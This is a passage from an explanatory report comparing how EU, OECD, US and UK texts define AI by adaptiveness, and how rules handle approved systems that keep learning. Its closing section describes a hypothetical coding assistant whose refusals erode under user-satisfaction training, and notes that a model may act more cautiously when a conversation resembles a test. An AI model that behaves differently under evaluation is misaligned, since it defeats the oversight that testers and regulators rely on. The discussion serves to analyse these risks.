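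The Commission also refers to adaptation, less clearly, in its list of software that falls outside the definition. It suggests excluding systems that infer only in a narrow way, because they have limited capacity to analyse patterns and "adjust autonomously their output". For example, a satellite operator might use machine learning to predict network traffic and allocate bandwidth. The system may adjust itself automatically, but the Commission would exclude it if the adjustments only make it run more efficiently and don't alter its decision-making model "in an intelligent way".

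This is hard to reconcile with the statement that adaptiveness is optional. If a system doesn't need to adapt, a limited ability to adapt is a strange reason to exclude it. Perhaps the Commission means only that an AI system fits each output to its input, which a frozen model also does. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

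The definition matters less than its prominence suggests, because the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no obligations under the Act. If a product is not high-risk and no ban or transparency rule applies to it, doubt about whether it meets the adaptiveness or inference criteria makes no practical difference.

The Digital Omnibus added one provision that treats learning and agents separately. Some high-risk systems need approval from an independent assessment body, and a new annex lists the kinds of technology for which such a body can apply to be designated. One code covers machine-learning systems that "learn from their environment". Another covers emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI", and the first code excludes anything that falls under the second. The EU legislature evidently thought that assessing a system that learns and assessing an agent call for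 different expertise, but the codes only concern assessors' competence and don't decide which systems carry duties. The annex also leaves "agentic AI" undefined, so it isn't obvious whether an ordinary language-model agent belongs there or under the separate code for generative AI.

### Where the OECD's "adaptiveness" came from

The EU took most of its wording from the OECD. Sun and colleagues reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that most official definitions are based on the OECD's, so an ambiguity in the OECD definition tends to carry over into the others.

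The OECD's 2019 definition described an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. It added that AI systems operate with varying levels of autonomy, but it didn't mention adaptiveness. In 2023 the member countries dropped the requirement that people define the objectives, added a reference to inference, and included "content" among the outputs to cover generative AI. They also changed the final sentence to "Different AI systems vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment."

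The OECD gave two reasons for rewriting that sentence. It wanted to describe an important group of systems that continue to evolve after release, such as recommender systems that adjust to a person's tastes and voice recognition that adjusts to a person's speech. The old phrase "operate with varying levels" could also suggest that one system's autonomy rises and falls over time, when the OECD meant that systems differ from one another in autonomy.

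The EU kept the phrase that the OECD had dropped. It also turned a remark about AI systems in general into a description of each system. In the OECD text, every system has some level of autonomy and adaptiveness, though the level may be very low. In the EU text, a system must have some autonomy but need not be adaptive.

In the OECD's 2024 explanatory memorandum, summarised in *What is AI?*, adaptiveness usually refers to machine-learning systems that "continue to evolve their models after initial development". The memorandum also describes autonomy as the degree to which a system can "learn or act" without human involvement, so learning is part of both concepts. A filter that retrains itself without anyone's approval would score highly on both for the same reason, so the two are less independent than the 2023 sentence implies.

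The memorandum's best argument for paying attention to adaptiveness concerns safety assurances. Suppose a tester approves the spam filter on Monday. Each night's update produces a new filter from the old one and that day's data, which can be written as

vₙ = U(vₙ₋₁, dₙ),

where vₙ is the filter after n nights, dₙ is the data from day n, and U is the update procedure. The tester examined only v₀. To vouch in advance for the filter a month later, the tester would have to consider every sequence of data it might receive. If each day's data could take only two forms, thirty days would allow 2³⁰ sequences, or more than a billion. Many of these would lead to nearly identical filters, so the real problem is smaller than the number suggests, but nobody could check them one by one.

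The OECD's partial remedy is to make automated tests part of the update process. The email company could require each night's filter to pass a fixed set of checks before it replaces the previous one. The OECD's argument is about old approvals, so it supports using adaptiveness to trigger re-assessment much more than using it to decide which systems need oversight in the first place, although both the OECD and the EU put the word "adaptiveness" in their definitions of AI.

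The OECD definition has no direct legal force because it is part of a recommendation, which commits governments politically but imposes no duties on companies. The OECD expects legislators to add criteria when they use the definition for a particular purpose.

The OECD's later work on agents uses the idea of adaptation more loosely. Its February 2026 working paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, compares existing definitions of agents with the elements of the OECD's own definition of an AI system. According to *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, in the trade publication PPC Land, the paper reviewed 18 sources and found objectives, outputs and autonomy in most definitions, while adaptiveness was frequent but not universal. The OECD's summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes agents as able to "adapt to changing inputs and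 contexts". An agent does that whenever it reads an error message and tries something else, even if it retains nothing afterwards. The 2024 memorandum, by contrast, was about lasting change in a model. A regulator who followed the OECD's suggestion to sort agents by "degree of adaptiveness" would first have to choose between these two meanings.

### The American definitions

The United States has no single legal definition of AI. Congress has passed at least two that are reused in other documents, and they differ greatly on learning.

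The chapter of the U.S. Code on the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) defines AI at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). Congress enacted the definition in January 2021 and stayed close to the OECD's 2019 wording, including the requirement that people define the objectives. It left out the sentence on autonomy and added that an AI system perceives its surroundings, turns those perceptions into models by automated analysis, and uses the models to work out options. Turning perceptions into models sounds somewhat like learning, but the text doesn't require it to continue after release. Congress defined machine learning separately, as an application of AI that gives systems the ability to learn and improve from data or experience. Learning is therefore a feature of one kind of AI and isn't part of the general definition.

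This chapter organises federal research and coordination, so the definition places no safety duties on a company that sells a coding agent. The definition can gain more force when other documents adopt it, as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did. That order also defined an "AI system" as any software or hardware that operates even partly using AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the statutory definition remains.

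The second is section 238(g) of the 2019 defence authorisation act, which Aspen Digital reproduces in *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*. It lists five alternatives, and a system needs to meet only one. The first covers systems that perform tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", or that "can learn from experience ...". The others include systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception or planning, systems designed to think or act like a human, and techniques, such as machine learning, that approximate a cognitive task.

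Learning is therefore sufficient under this text but not necessary. The spam filter qualifies because it learns, and the coding agent because it works alone in unpredictable conditions. If the firm requires an engineer to approve every command, the agent may no longer meet that description, but it still qualifies because the third alternative includes neural networks.

The European Commission and section 238(g) could classify the satellite system differently, for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous it is. The Commission would probably exclude it even though it adjusts itself, while section 238(g) would include it if it improves with experience.

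The American clause also has no equivalent of the phrase "after deployment". A model that learned from data for three months and was then frozen did improve when exposed to data sets, but it is debatable whether it still "can learn". The drafters had little need to settle this, because another of the definition's alternatives will almost always cover such a model.

Section 238(g) has practical effect through memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025 to govern federal agencies' own use of AI. The memorandum adopts the section's definition and says it covers systems whether or not they are autonomous. It reserves its main safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. If an agency buys the coding agent, whether it counts as high-impact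 depends on what the agency will use it for, regardless of whether the agent learns.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, describes an AI model as a system that varies in its level of autonomy and can infer from its input how to generate outputs. This is recognisably the OECD's wording, but it leaves out adaptiveness. The omission changes little, because the law's duties fall on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation.

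Colorado has stopped using "artificial intelligence" as its regulated term. Its 2024 AI Act had an OECD-style definition based on inference. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed SB 26-189, which replaces that act with rules on "automated decision-making technology". The Particle.news article *Colorado Narrows AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules With Decision-Focused Framework* summarises the new term as systems that process personal data to produce outputs, such as scores or rankings, that people use to make or guide decisions about individuals. The duties arise when such a tool materially influences a "consequential" decision about a consumer, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

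Under that description, a tool that scores loan applications would be covered whether it learned every night, once or never. The coding agent would normally not be covered, however capable it was, because it doesn't make decisions about consumers. That exclusion suits a consumer-protection law, but it would be a serious gap in a law meant to prevent cyberattacks.

### Britain's two-part definition

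The British government came closest to making learning central. Its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, identified AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy, rather than defining it formally. The government argued that these characteristics made AI hard to regulate, because adaptivity makes it difficult to explain why a system produced a result and autonomy makes it difficult to say who is responsible for that result.

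The white paper used "adaptivity" more broadly than the word suggests, applying it to systems that developers train "once or continually". Its concern was that training produces patterns of inference that nobody planned, so even a model with frozen weights counts as adaptive from its first day. The OECD's 2024 memorandum makes a very similar remark about training beside its discussion of change after deployment. It therefore puts two ideas under one heading, that nobody wrote the system's rules by hand, which is true of nearly all current AI, and that the system's behavior will change over time, which is true of only some.

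The white paper's definition never became law. The government asked existing regulators to apply five general principles within their own fields, and confirmed that approach in February 2024. The Labour government elected that July said it would legislate for the most powerful models instead, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

### The texts side by side

| Instrument | Learning | Autonomy | Inference | Legal effect |
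|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 3(1) | Optional after release | Necessary, but a low bar | Necessary | Binding; most systems it covers carry no duties |
| OECD definition, 2019 | Not mentioned | Systems vary | Not mentioned | Not binding; replaced in 2023 |
| OECD definition, 2023 | Systems vary after release | Systems vary | Necessary | Not binding, but widely copied |
| 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | Not required; machine learning has its own definition | Not mentioned | Necessary | Statute on federal research and coordination |
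| Section 238(g), 2019 defence act | Sufficient, with no reference to release | Sufficient in unpredictable conditions | Not mentioned | Statute; other federal documents borrow it |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | As in section 238(g) | Not required | Not mentioned | Binds federal agencies |
| California SB 53 | Not mentioned | Systems vary | Necessary | In effect since January 2026; duties only for frontier developers |
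| Colorado SB 26-189 | Not part of the test | Not required | Not part of the test | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| UK white paper, 2023 | Central, but includes training before release | Central | Part of adaptivity | Never became law |

More of the binding texts refer to inference than to learning after release. Legislators added a second test, based on use or computation, where they wanted to regulate something specific, such as federal decisions about people's rights or the largest models. No government in the table relies on learning after release to decide which systems are subject to duties.

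### Does an agent's memory count as adaptiveness?

The coding agent's memory file changes the agent's behavior from one week to the next without changing its weights. Whether this counts as "adaptiveness" under the AI Act is unsettled. Nannini and colleagues think it does, reading the clause to cover "in-context learning, memory accumulation, and behavioral adjustment based on feedback". They present this as the plain meaning of the words, so it is worth checking against what the EU institutions have written.

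Recital 12 refers to self-learning capabilities that allow "the system to change while in use". The Commission's guidelines refer instead to changes in the system's *behaviour*. Both versions support Nannini and colleagues' position, because both are about the system and a memory file is part of the system. The Commission's version supports it more strongly, because it focuses on what the agent does rather than which component has changed.

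The Commission adds that an adapted system may give different results from the previous one "for the same inputs". Suppose an engineer gives an agent the same request before and after a week of work, and the response differs because the agent's memory has changed. If "input" means the request, the input is the same and the behaviour has changed, so the agent has adapted. But the scaffold places the relevant notes from memory in the text that the model receives. If "input" means all of that text, the input has changed too, and the model responds to it exactly as it would have on the first day.

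The first reading fits Article 3(1) better, because the article defines an AI system and the input in question is what that system receives. An engineer would see the notes as something the agent already has. The opposing view has some support, however, because the OECD's *What is AI?* counts "data relevant to the task" as a possible input to a system in operation, and a saved note might qualify.

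Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent can answer the same request differently even when its memory hasn't changed. Applying this test would therefore require running the request many times with the old memory and many times with the new one, then comparing how often each kind of response occurs.

The term "self-learning" is harder to reconcile with the view of Nannini and colleagues. The Commission explains it as the ability to learn automatically, find new patterns, or identify relationships in data beyond the original training. That sounds like machine learning rather than saving a sentence in a file. The OECD's reference to systems that evolve "their models" supports this reading, and it deserves some weight because the EU took the word from the OECD.

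The OECD's own examples weaken this objection. A music service can adapt to a listener by keeping a record of recent songs and giving it to a model whose weights never change. A voice recognition system can likewise store a profile of a speaker. If these are standard cases of adaptiveness, a system can be adaptive without changing its weights. According to the OECD's 2024 memorandum, quoted by Sun and colleagues, a model's parameters usually stay fixed after deployment, so few systems would count as adaptive if the term required weight changes.

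Whether an agent's memory counts as self-learning probably depends on what the memory does. Anthropic's "dreaming" feature fits the Commission's description well, because it finds patterns in an agent's past sessions by itself and keeps them in the notes. The note about starting the database is a slightly weaker case, since an engineer supplied the command, but the agent wrote the note and acts on it later. An instruction that an engineer types into the memory file changes the system, but it is hard to call that self-learning.

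In-context learning is the most doubtful item on Nannini and colleagues' list. A model that picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt changes its behaviour during use, and recital 12 doesn't require the change to last. But once the session ends, there is no "adapted system" left to compare with the previous one. Counting in-context learning would also make nearly every chatbot adaptive, so the term would be of little use for telling systems apart.

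Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, finds a related confusion across eleven regulatory and industry frameworks, whose definitions of agentic AI regularly conflate what a model can do with how developers have built the agent around it. The dispute over memory comes from the same confusion, since the agent has learned but the model inside it hasn't.

The coding agent is an AI system under Article 3(1) whether or not its memory counts as adaptiveness, because the definition makes adaptiveness optional. The dispute matters for rules in which adaptiveness plays a part, including the Act's provisions on high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Nannini and colleagues also report that the draft European standard on risk management requires providers to consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness when they identify its risks. If memory doesn't count, a provider could describe its recruitment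 agent as non-adaptive and say little about the notes the agent accumulates on candidates, even though those notes may be the main way its decisions change. By early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents that would rule this out.

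## What does the law require when an approved system keeps learning?

Under the EU's AI Act and American medical-device law, an approved system can keep learning without a new approval if its developer described the expected changes in advance and the original assessment covered them. An unplanned change can require a new assessment if it affects safety or legal compliance, or gives the system a new purpose. Learning therefore already affects whether an approval remains valid, although no government uses it to decide which systems carry legal duties.

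### A CV-ranking tool under the AI Act

Suppose a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The AI Act treats such tools as high-risk. Once the high-risk rules apply, in December 2027, the vendor will have to complete a conformity assessment before selling the tool. This is a documented check that the tool meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. For recruitment tools, the vendor carries out the check itself.

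Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification only if the provider didn't plan for it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the tool's purpose. Under Article 43(4), learning after release isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined the changes in advance, assessed them and recorded them in the technical documentation.

Suppose the tool retrains every month on recent applications. The vendor's assessment describes the data, the retraining method and the lowest acceptable accuracy for each group of applicants. A monthly update that stays within those limits needs no new assessment. If an update pushes accuracy for applicants over fifty below the limit, the original assessment no longer covers it. Accuracy is one of the Act's requirements, so the vendor would probably have to assess the tool again before keeping that version in use.

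Recital 128 of the Act gives the same exemption for planned learning, but its general rule calls for a new assessment when a change "may affect" compliance, whereas Article 3(23) refers to a change that does affect it. Only the article is binding, but a vendor can't know whether a change has affected compliance without testing, so it makes sense to test after any change that might affect it.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) applies these rules to several changes a retailer or vendor might make to a recruitment tool. CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators, companies and universities. The table gives the probable result of each change.

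| Change | Substantial modification? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer also uses the tool to judge staff for promotion, adds attendance and performance data, and has it analyse candidates' videos | Probably yes | The purpose, data and functions are new, and nobody assessed them |
| The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies | Unclear | The purpose is still recruitment, but the assessment covered only entry-level jobs |
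| The retailer retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications | Probably not, if the assessment covered it | The data are of the same kind, though accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page | Unclear | The code and training data stay the same, but different people reach the shortlist |
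| The vendor replaces the language model inside the tool with a newer version | Depends on the assessment | The tool's accuracy changes significantly |

Only the retraining is clearly learning, but the settings change, which takes a few clicks, could alter more people's prospects than a month of retraining. The test under Article 3(23) is whether someone planned the change and what effect it has. Learning is one of several ways an unplanned effect can arise.

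If the retailer substantially modifies the system and so takes on the provider's duties, the original vendor has to give it information and reasonable technical access. But CERRE finds nothing in the Act that directly requires the retailer to tell the vendor about the modification, so the vendor may not know that its help is needed.

The rules also let vendors choose how much to assess at the start. A broad description of future changes makes later assessments less likely, but the vendor has to show that the tool would still comply after any of them. Because recruitment vendors assess themselves, nobody outside the company has to approve the description before the tool goes on sale, and an authority that thinks it is too broad can challenge it only afterward.

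### Feedback loops

Article 15(4) creates a duty specifically for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Their providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the data the system receives later. This duty applies even if the provider planned every update.

The CV tool shows how such a loop could form. Suppose it ranks applicants with gaps in their employment slightly too low. The retailer interviews only the top fifty, so it hires fewer people with gaps and collects fewer examples of them doing well. At the next retraining, the lack of examples counts as evidence against people with gaps, and the tool ranks them even lower. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, and the accuracy figures may look fine because the retailer never finds out how the people it rejected would have performed.

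One remedy is to interview a few randomly chosen applicants from lower in the ranking each month and include their results in the training data. This takes some of the interviewers' time but provides evidence that the tool's choices would otherwise exclude. A tool that never retrained would keep its original bias, but the bias wouldn't grow in this way. Feedback loops are therefore a good reason to add a duty for systems that learn, on top of the general rule about changes.

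### Four layers of change

A provider that tracked only changes to a model's weights would miss many changes that affect an AI system's risks. CERRE suggests official guidance should distinguish four layers at which changes occur.

| Layer | Examples from CERRE | What it could mean for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Training on new data or human feedback, new types of input | The vendor retrains the ranking model |
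| System | New tools, data sources, scaffolding or standing instructions | The tool begins to search applicants' public profiles |
| Safeguards | Different input or output filters, new safety thresholds | The vendor loosens a filter that hides applicants' ages |
| Organisation | Changes in human oversight or in who monitors the system | A recruiter who used to read every rejected CV now reads one in twenty |

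The last example involves no technical change, but it removes most of the chances to catch a mistake. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so the change could well affect compliance.

Learning outside the weights belongs mainly to the system layer. Suppose the vendor turns the CV tool into an agent that saves notes on past hiring rounds. After one round it notes that applicants from a certain town often turn down offers, and it ranks later applicants from that town lower. Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits this case well. But the recital also refers to changes in "the algorithm", and a vendor could argue that the algorithm has not changed.

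That argument wouldn't help the vendor much. If the notes count as learning, the exemption covers only the effects that the vendor planned and assessed. If they don't, Article 3(23) still covers any unplanned "change" to the system that affects compliance. The vendor could argue that a new note is ordinary data rather than a change to the system, but that would be an odd way to describe a note that alters how the tool ranks people. The dispute over what counts as learning therefore matters less for re-assessment than it might seem.

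### One approved update and four hospital systems

CERRE also describes a hospital that connects four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate when it suggests doses of anaesthetic. System C monitors patients on the ward afterwards, and sounds an alarm sooner for those System A rated high-risk. System D helps staff allocate beds, based partly on System C's results. Each vendor has assessed its own system, and each system works acceptably by itself.

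System A's vendor then retrains it on data from a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. A change plan covers the update, so the update alone probably isn't a substantial modification. But the other systems' vendors tested their products with the old scores.

Suppose System A estimated an 80-year-old patient's risk of serious complications at 12% before the update and estimates it at 8% afterwards. If the hospital treats anything above 10% as high-risk, the patient moves into the low-risk group, and System C now waits for a larger change in heart rate before it alerts a nurse. The new estimate may be correct, but System C's vendor chose its alarm settings for the patients whom the old System A rated low-risk, and that group included fewer people like this one. An unchanged System C can therefore miss a deterioration that it would have caught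 before the update.

None of the four vendors has an obvious duty to reassess anything. CERRE points to the Act's rules on written agreements between suppliers and on monitoring after release as the most relevant, but considers it unsettled who is responsible for what. As a practical safeguard, System A's vendor could announce each recalibration in advance, so that the hospital could test the whole chain on old patient records before switching over. A re-assessment trigger that applies to one product at a time can't replace that test, because the problem lies in how the products connect.

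### The missing guidance

Article 96 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification. The Commission included them in its plans for 2026, according to the Cypriot EOC's repost of *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. They were still in preparation when CERRE published its paper in June.

CERRE asks for general criteria, a classification of changes like the four layers, and lists of changes that do and don't normally count. It recommends writing these for engineers as much as for lawyers, since engineers make most of the changes. Two existing texts could serve as models. EU guidance on medical devices gives examples of significant and minor software changes and includes a flowchart. One criterion in draft guidance under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, is whether an update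 creates new ways to attack a product or makes a known attack more likely.

CERRE also urges the Commission not to interpret the term so broadly that companies avoid improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which gave support or input to the series of papers, would benefit from that advice, though CERRE states that the views are its author's alone. The concern is still reasonable, because some vendors would leave a known weakness in place if fixing it required months of paperwork.

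### American medical devices

A 2019 discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, distinguished "locked" algorithms from adaptive ones. A locked algorithm always gives the same result for the same input and doesn't change with use, while an adaptive one changes through a defined learning process. The AI devices the FDA had authorised until then were typically locked. Under the ordinary rules, a manufacturer that significantly changed a device's software had to apply again, which would have made frequent learning impractical.

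The paper proposed that manufacturers submit their future changes for review with the device. Congress gave these predetermined change control plans a statutory basis in 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan have three parts. The "description of modifications" lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The "modification protocol" explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, including which data it will use. The "impact assessment" covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will limit the risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each.

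Patient-monitoring software is one of the guidance's six examples, and the 2019 paper had already used a similar case. The software reads heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen levels from patients in intensive care, and sounds an alarm when it detects that a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies.

Suppose the authorised version detects 92% of emergencies and gives forty false alarms a day on a large ward. The plan's description of modifications would say that the manufacturer will retrain the system on new patient recordings to reduce false alarms. The protocol would require a test on recordings that the manufacturer kept out of training, and would allow release only if detection stayed at 92% or higher for every age group. The impact assessment would weigh the risk that the retrained system, in giving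 fewer alarms, misses unusual emergencies against the benefit that nurses take alarms more seriously when fewer are false.

If the retrained version detects 93% of emergencies and gives twenty-eight false alarms a day, the manufacturer can release it. Suppose the manufacturer then discovers that the software can also predict instability fifteen minutes before it begins. In the FDA's 2019 example, adding that claim requires a new review because the plan covered only better detection. Even if the new version is more useful in every respect, doctors would use a prediction differently from an alarm, and nobody has examined what happens when the prediction is wrong.

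These plans suit periodic retraining better than learning from one patient to the next. The protocol has sections on data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, so a manufacturer normally collects data, trains a new version, tests it and then releases it. The device stays the same between releases. A plan can allow software to install updates automatically, but a device that learned continuously would need a reliable test after every small change. Often there would be too few new patients to test it on.

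The American arrangement has one clear advantage over the EU's treatment of recruitment tools. The FDA reads a plan before the device goes on sale and can reject one that is too vague, while the CV tool's vendor judges its own plan. But reviewing plans takes the regulator's time, which is easier to justify for an intensive-care alarm than for every product that retrains.

### Colorado's exemption

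Outside medicine, Colorado's 2024 AI Act included a similar exemption. The act would have required companies using high-risk systems for decisions such as hiring or lending to assess each system's impact every year and within ninety days of an "intentional and substantial modification". A change from continued learning would not have counted as such a modification if the company or its contractor had predetermined it in the first impact assessment and the technical documentation included it.

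This exemption resembled Article 43(4) but gave the job of predicting the changes to the deployer instead of the provider. That is questionable, because a bank that buys a credit-scoring system usually knows less than the provider about how the system learns. Colorado postponed the act until June 2026 and replaced it before that date, so the exemption was dropped before it took effect.

### Thirty small changes

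Planned updates can also add up to a large change that nobody reviewed. Suppose a hospital uses software that assesses photographs of skin lesions, and its accuracy for patients with dark skin is 90% when the regulator approves it. The manufacturer retrains it thirty times, and each update lowers that figure by 0.2 points. After n updates, accuracy for these patients is

aₙ = 90 − 0.2n,

so a₃₀ = 84. If the plan requires a review only when a single update changes accuracy by more than 2 points, no update comes close. The software has lost 6 points, three times the limit, without any review.

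Overall accuracy can rise while accuracy for patients with dark skin falls. Suppose they make up a tenth of all patients, and each update lowers accuracy for them by 0.2 points and raises it for everyone else by 0.1. After thirty updates, overall accuracy has risen by 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 6 = 2.1 points, so a manufacturer that checked only the overall figure would report steady improvement.

Testing each update for each group wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. If the manufacturer draws a new sample of 1,000 photographs from patients with dark skin for each test, chance alone typically moves a score near 90% by about one point in either direction. That variation would hide a drop of 0.2 points, although a drop of 6 points would be obvious.

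The better rule is to compare each version with the one the regulator approved, not with the previous version. A 2-point limit measured this way requires a review at the eleventh update, when the loss reaches 2.2 points. The test set would have to be large enough to keep false alarms rare. After the review, the manufacturer shouldn't simply treat the weaker version as the new standard, or the decline could start again.

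Neither the AI Act nor the FDA's guidance requires manufacturers to write the flawed version of the rule. CERRE reads the Act as requiring learning to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, and a provider could set those limits as a minimum accuracy for every group. But because providers choose the limits, a careless one could set them per update instead. As a safeguard, CERRE suggests periodically checking whether small updates together amount to a substantial modification, though it notes that this would add to companies' costs.

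Participants in a British workshop in February 2026 reached much the same view. They included doctors, companies, researchers and staff from the MHRA, which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK. Their views aren't official policy. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports strong agreement that regulators need to consider cumulative change, but uncertainty about when many small updates make a product "new". Participants thought a good plan should define how the manufacturer tracks successive updates and how much total change would require it to seek reassessment.

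Stopping updates can also be unsafe, as one of the workshop's cases shows. DeepX AI makes a tool that helps pharmacies assess skin lesions for possible cancer, and British data include too few images of darker skin. Participants supported the idea of plans that allow retraining to close such gaps, as long as the results stay within agreed limits. A tool that couldn't change without a full reassessment might keep a known weakness for longer.

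### Britain's proposal for continuous monitoring

British law doesn't yet formally provide for change control plans, though the MHRA supports them. ABHI, a trade association for health technology companies, complained in evidence to the regulator that UK guidance doesn't turn the distinction between locked and continuously learning systems into practical rules. ABHI's members would benefit from an easier route for updates, but the MHRA's workshop report also describes the existing guidance as general and untested.

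In September 2026, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body the MHRA had set up a year earlier, proposed a broader change. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises two recommendations that bear directly on learning. The first is staged authorisation, which the Commission compares to the L-plates on British learner drivers' cars. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight limits, and the MHRA would grant fuller authorisation once the model had proved safe in practice. The second is to replace a single approval with continuous monitoring throughout a device's working life.

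The Commission argues that changes in adaptive devices will become harder to identify and assess before sale. The current rules don't easily allow the regular updates that keep a model safe, according to passages from the Commission's report quoted in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The Commission also wants manufacturers to report on performance more regularly, and fines for those that break the rules.

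Staged authorisation and monitoring solve different problems. A trial period can reveal how a model performs in real hospitals, which laboratory tests often can't. But a model that keeps learning after full authorisation may no longer perform as it did in the trial, so it needs monitoring during that later period.

Monitoring can also detect a loss of safety when the device has not changed. One of the workshop's other cases was a language-model tool that summarises patients' notes for doctors in the National Health Service (NHS), who review each summary and can correct it. Participants worried that doctors would check less carefully as they came to trust the tool, and suggested watching for signs such as shorter review times. If reviews fall from two minutes to twenty seconds, more of the tool's errors will reach patients' records, but a rule triggered only by software changes would not apply.

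Someone has to collect and interpret the data. Jennifer Dixon heads the Health Foundation, the charity that carried out research for the Commission. In the MHRA's announcement, she says the real test is whether the NHS has the staff, skills and systems to monitor AI at the necessary scale. For rare diseases, funding is not the only difficulty, because the data also arrives slowly. The workshop considered Eye2Gene, a research tool that helps identify inherited eye diseases. Each hospital sees few patients with these diseases, and genetic results can take a long time to arrive, so the tool's performance could decline for years before this was clear from the data.

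The government accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations in October (Robinson, 2026, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*). It still has to turn them into rules, including which measures manufacturers must report and which results would lead the MHRA to restrict or withdraw an authorisation, so "continuous monitoring" is so far more an intention than a trigger for oversight.

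### Why plans suit narrow devices better than agents

A change plan works when the manufacturer can list the likely changes, choose a test for each and recognise a bad result. The intensive-care monitor meets these conditions because it receives a few kinds of signal and makes one kind of judgement, and doctors can find out afterwards whether the patient was unstable.

The NHS summarisation tool is harder to plan for, although it also does only one job. Its behaviour depends on the language model, the software that directs the model, the documents it receives and its settings, and a change to one can alter the effect of the others. Its output also varies between runs, so a test has to measure how often summaries contain made-up facts, omit important information or emphasise the wrong things. Workshop participants thought a plan could cover small changes to the tool's instructions. They expected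 most plans not to cover a switch to a different version of the language model, which is a problem because suppliers replace their models often.

Even a specialised device can grow beyond what its plan covers. Eye2Gene's developers expect to add more genes as scientists discover their role in disease. A fixed set of test cases would then represent less of what the tool does, but if the developers updated the set, they would change the standard the regulator had agreed to use to judge the tool.

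Open-ended agents add a problem that better tests can't solve, because many have no approved version to compare later ones with. CERRE notes that general-purpose systems usually go on sale without a conformity assessment for a particular purpose. Suppose a company gives all its staff a general assistant, and the personnel department first uses it to summarise CVs, then to compare candidates. Its use has moved towards recruitment without any technical change, and CERRE considers it unclear when the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. An agent with access to the company's files might also begin comparing candidates by itself as one step in a larger task. The Act's rule, Article 25(1)(c), concerns someone who changes a system's intended purpose, but in this case nobody decided to change it.

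Some agents do work narrow enough for a plan. The vendor of the recruitment agent can't predict every note the agent will write, but it can allow notes about interview scheduling and block notes about applicants' backgrounds. Every week the vendor could have the agent rank the same 500 CVs, once with its approved memory and once with its current memory, and restore the approved memory if the rankings for any group changed too much. That would treat memory much as the FDA treats retraining. This is possible because the agent ranks CVs every week and the vendor knows what a fair ranking looks like.

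The coding agent has no equivalent set of 500 cases. It may repair a payments page this week and move a database the next, and the firm can't learn much about how it will do the second job by testing it on the first. It could also gain more from a month of notes and new tools than the CV tool gains from a year of retraining. But the AI Act doesn't normally classify it as high-risk, so it doesn't go through a conformity assessment and has no approval to renew, however much it learns.

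## Does learning pick out the systems that need oversight?

Learning picks out systems whose test results may go out of date. These aren't always the systems that can do serious harm. In experiments, agents often become less safe as they accumulate experience, but models also differ greatly in safety before they accumulate any.

### Why an evaluation can expire

A safety evaluation is useful only if the system people use behaves like the one the testers examined. The January 2026 post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the usual sequence, in which a developer gives a model M to a government institute, the institute tests it and reports on its abilities and risks, and the developer then releases it. If M keeps learning after release, people use changed versions, M′ and later M″, which the report doesn't describe.

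The post's imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, shows how this could happen. Suppose testers find that CodeBot has little knowledge of how to exploit software flaws. After release it learns from security researchers, who have good reasons to discuss such flaws, and six months later it has far more knowledge than the testers reported. Its refusals may weaken too. When CodeBot declines a request, some users reply that they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. If training rewards CodeBot for satisfying users, it will learn to comply sooner, including with the few who are lying.

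A neural network does not keep safe behaviour separate from its other skills, so new learning that makes it forget old skills can also weaken its refusals. Documentation goes out of date as the model changes, and after an accident investigators may struggle to tell whether the original training or later learning was responsible. Frequent retesting helps only partly, because a model that learns from everything it encounters also learns from the tests and may come to behave more cautiously when a conversation resembles one.

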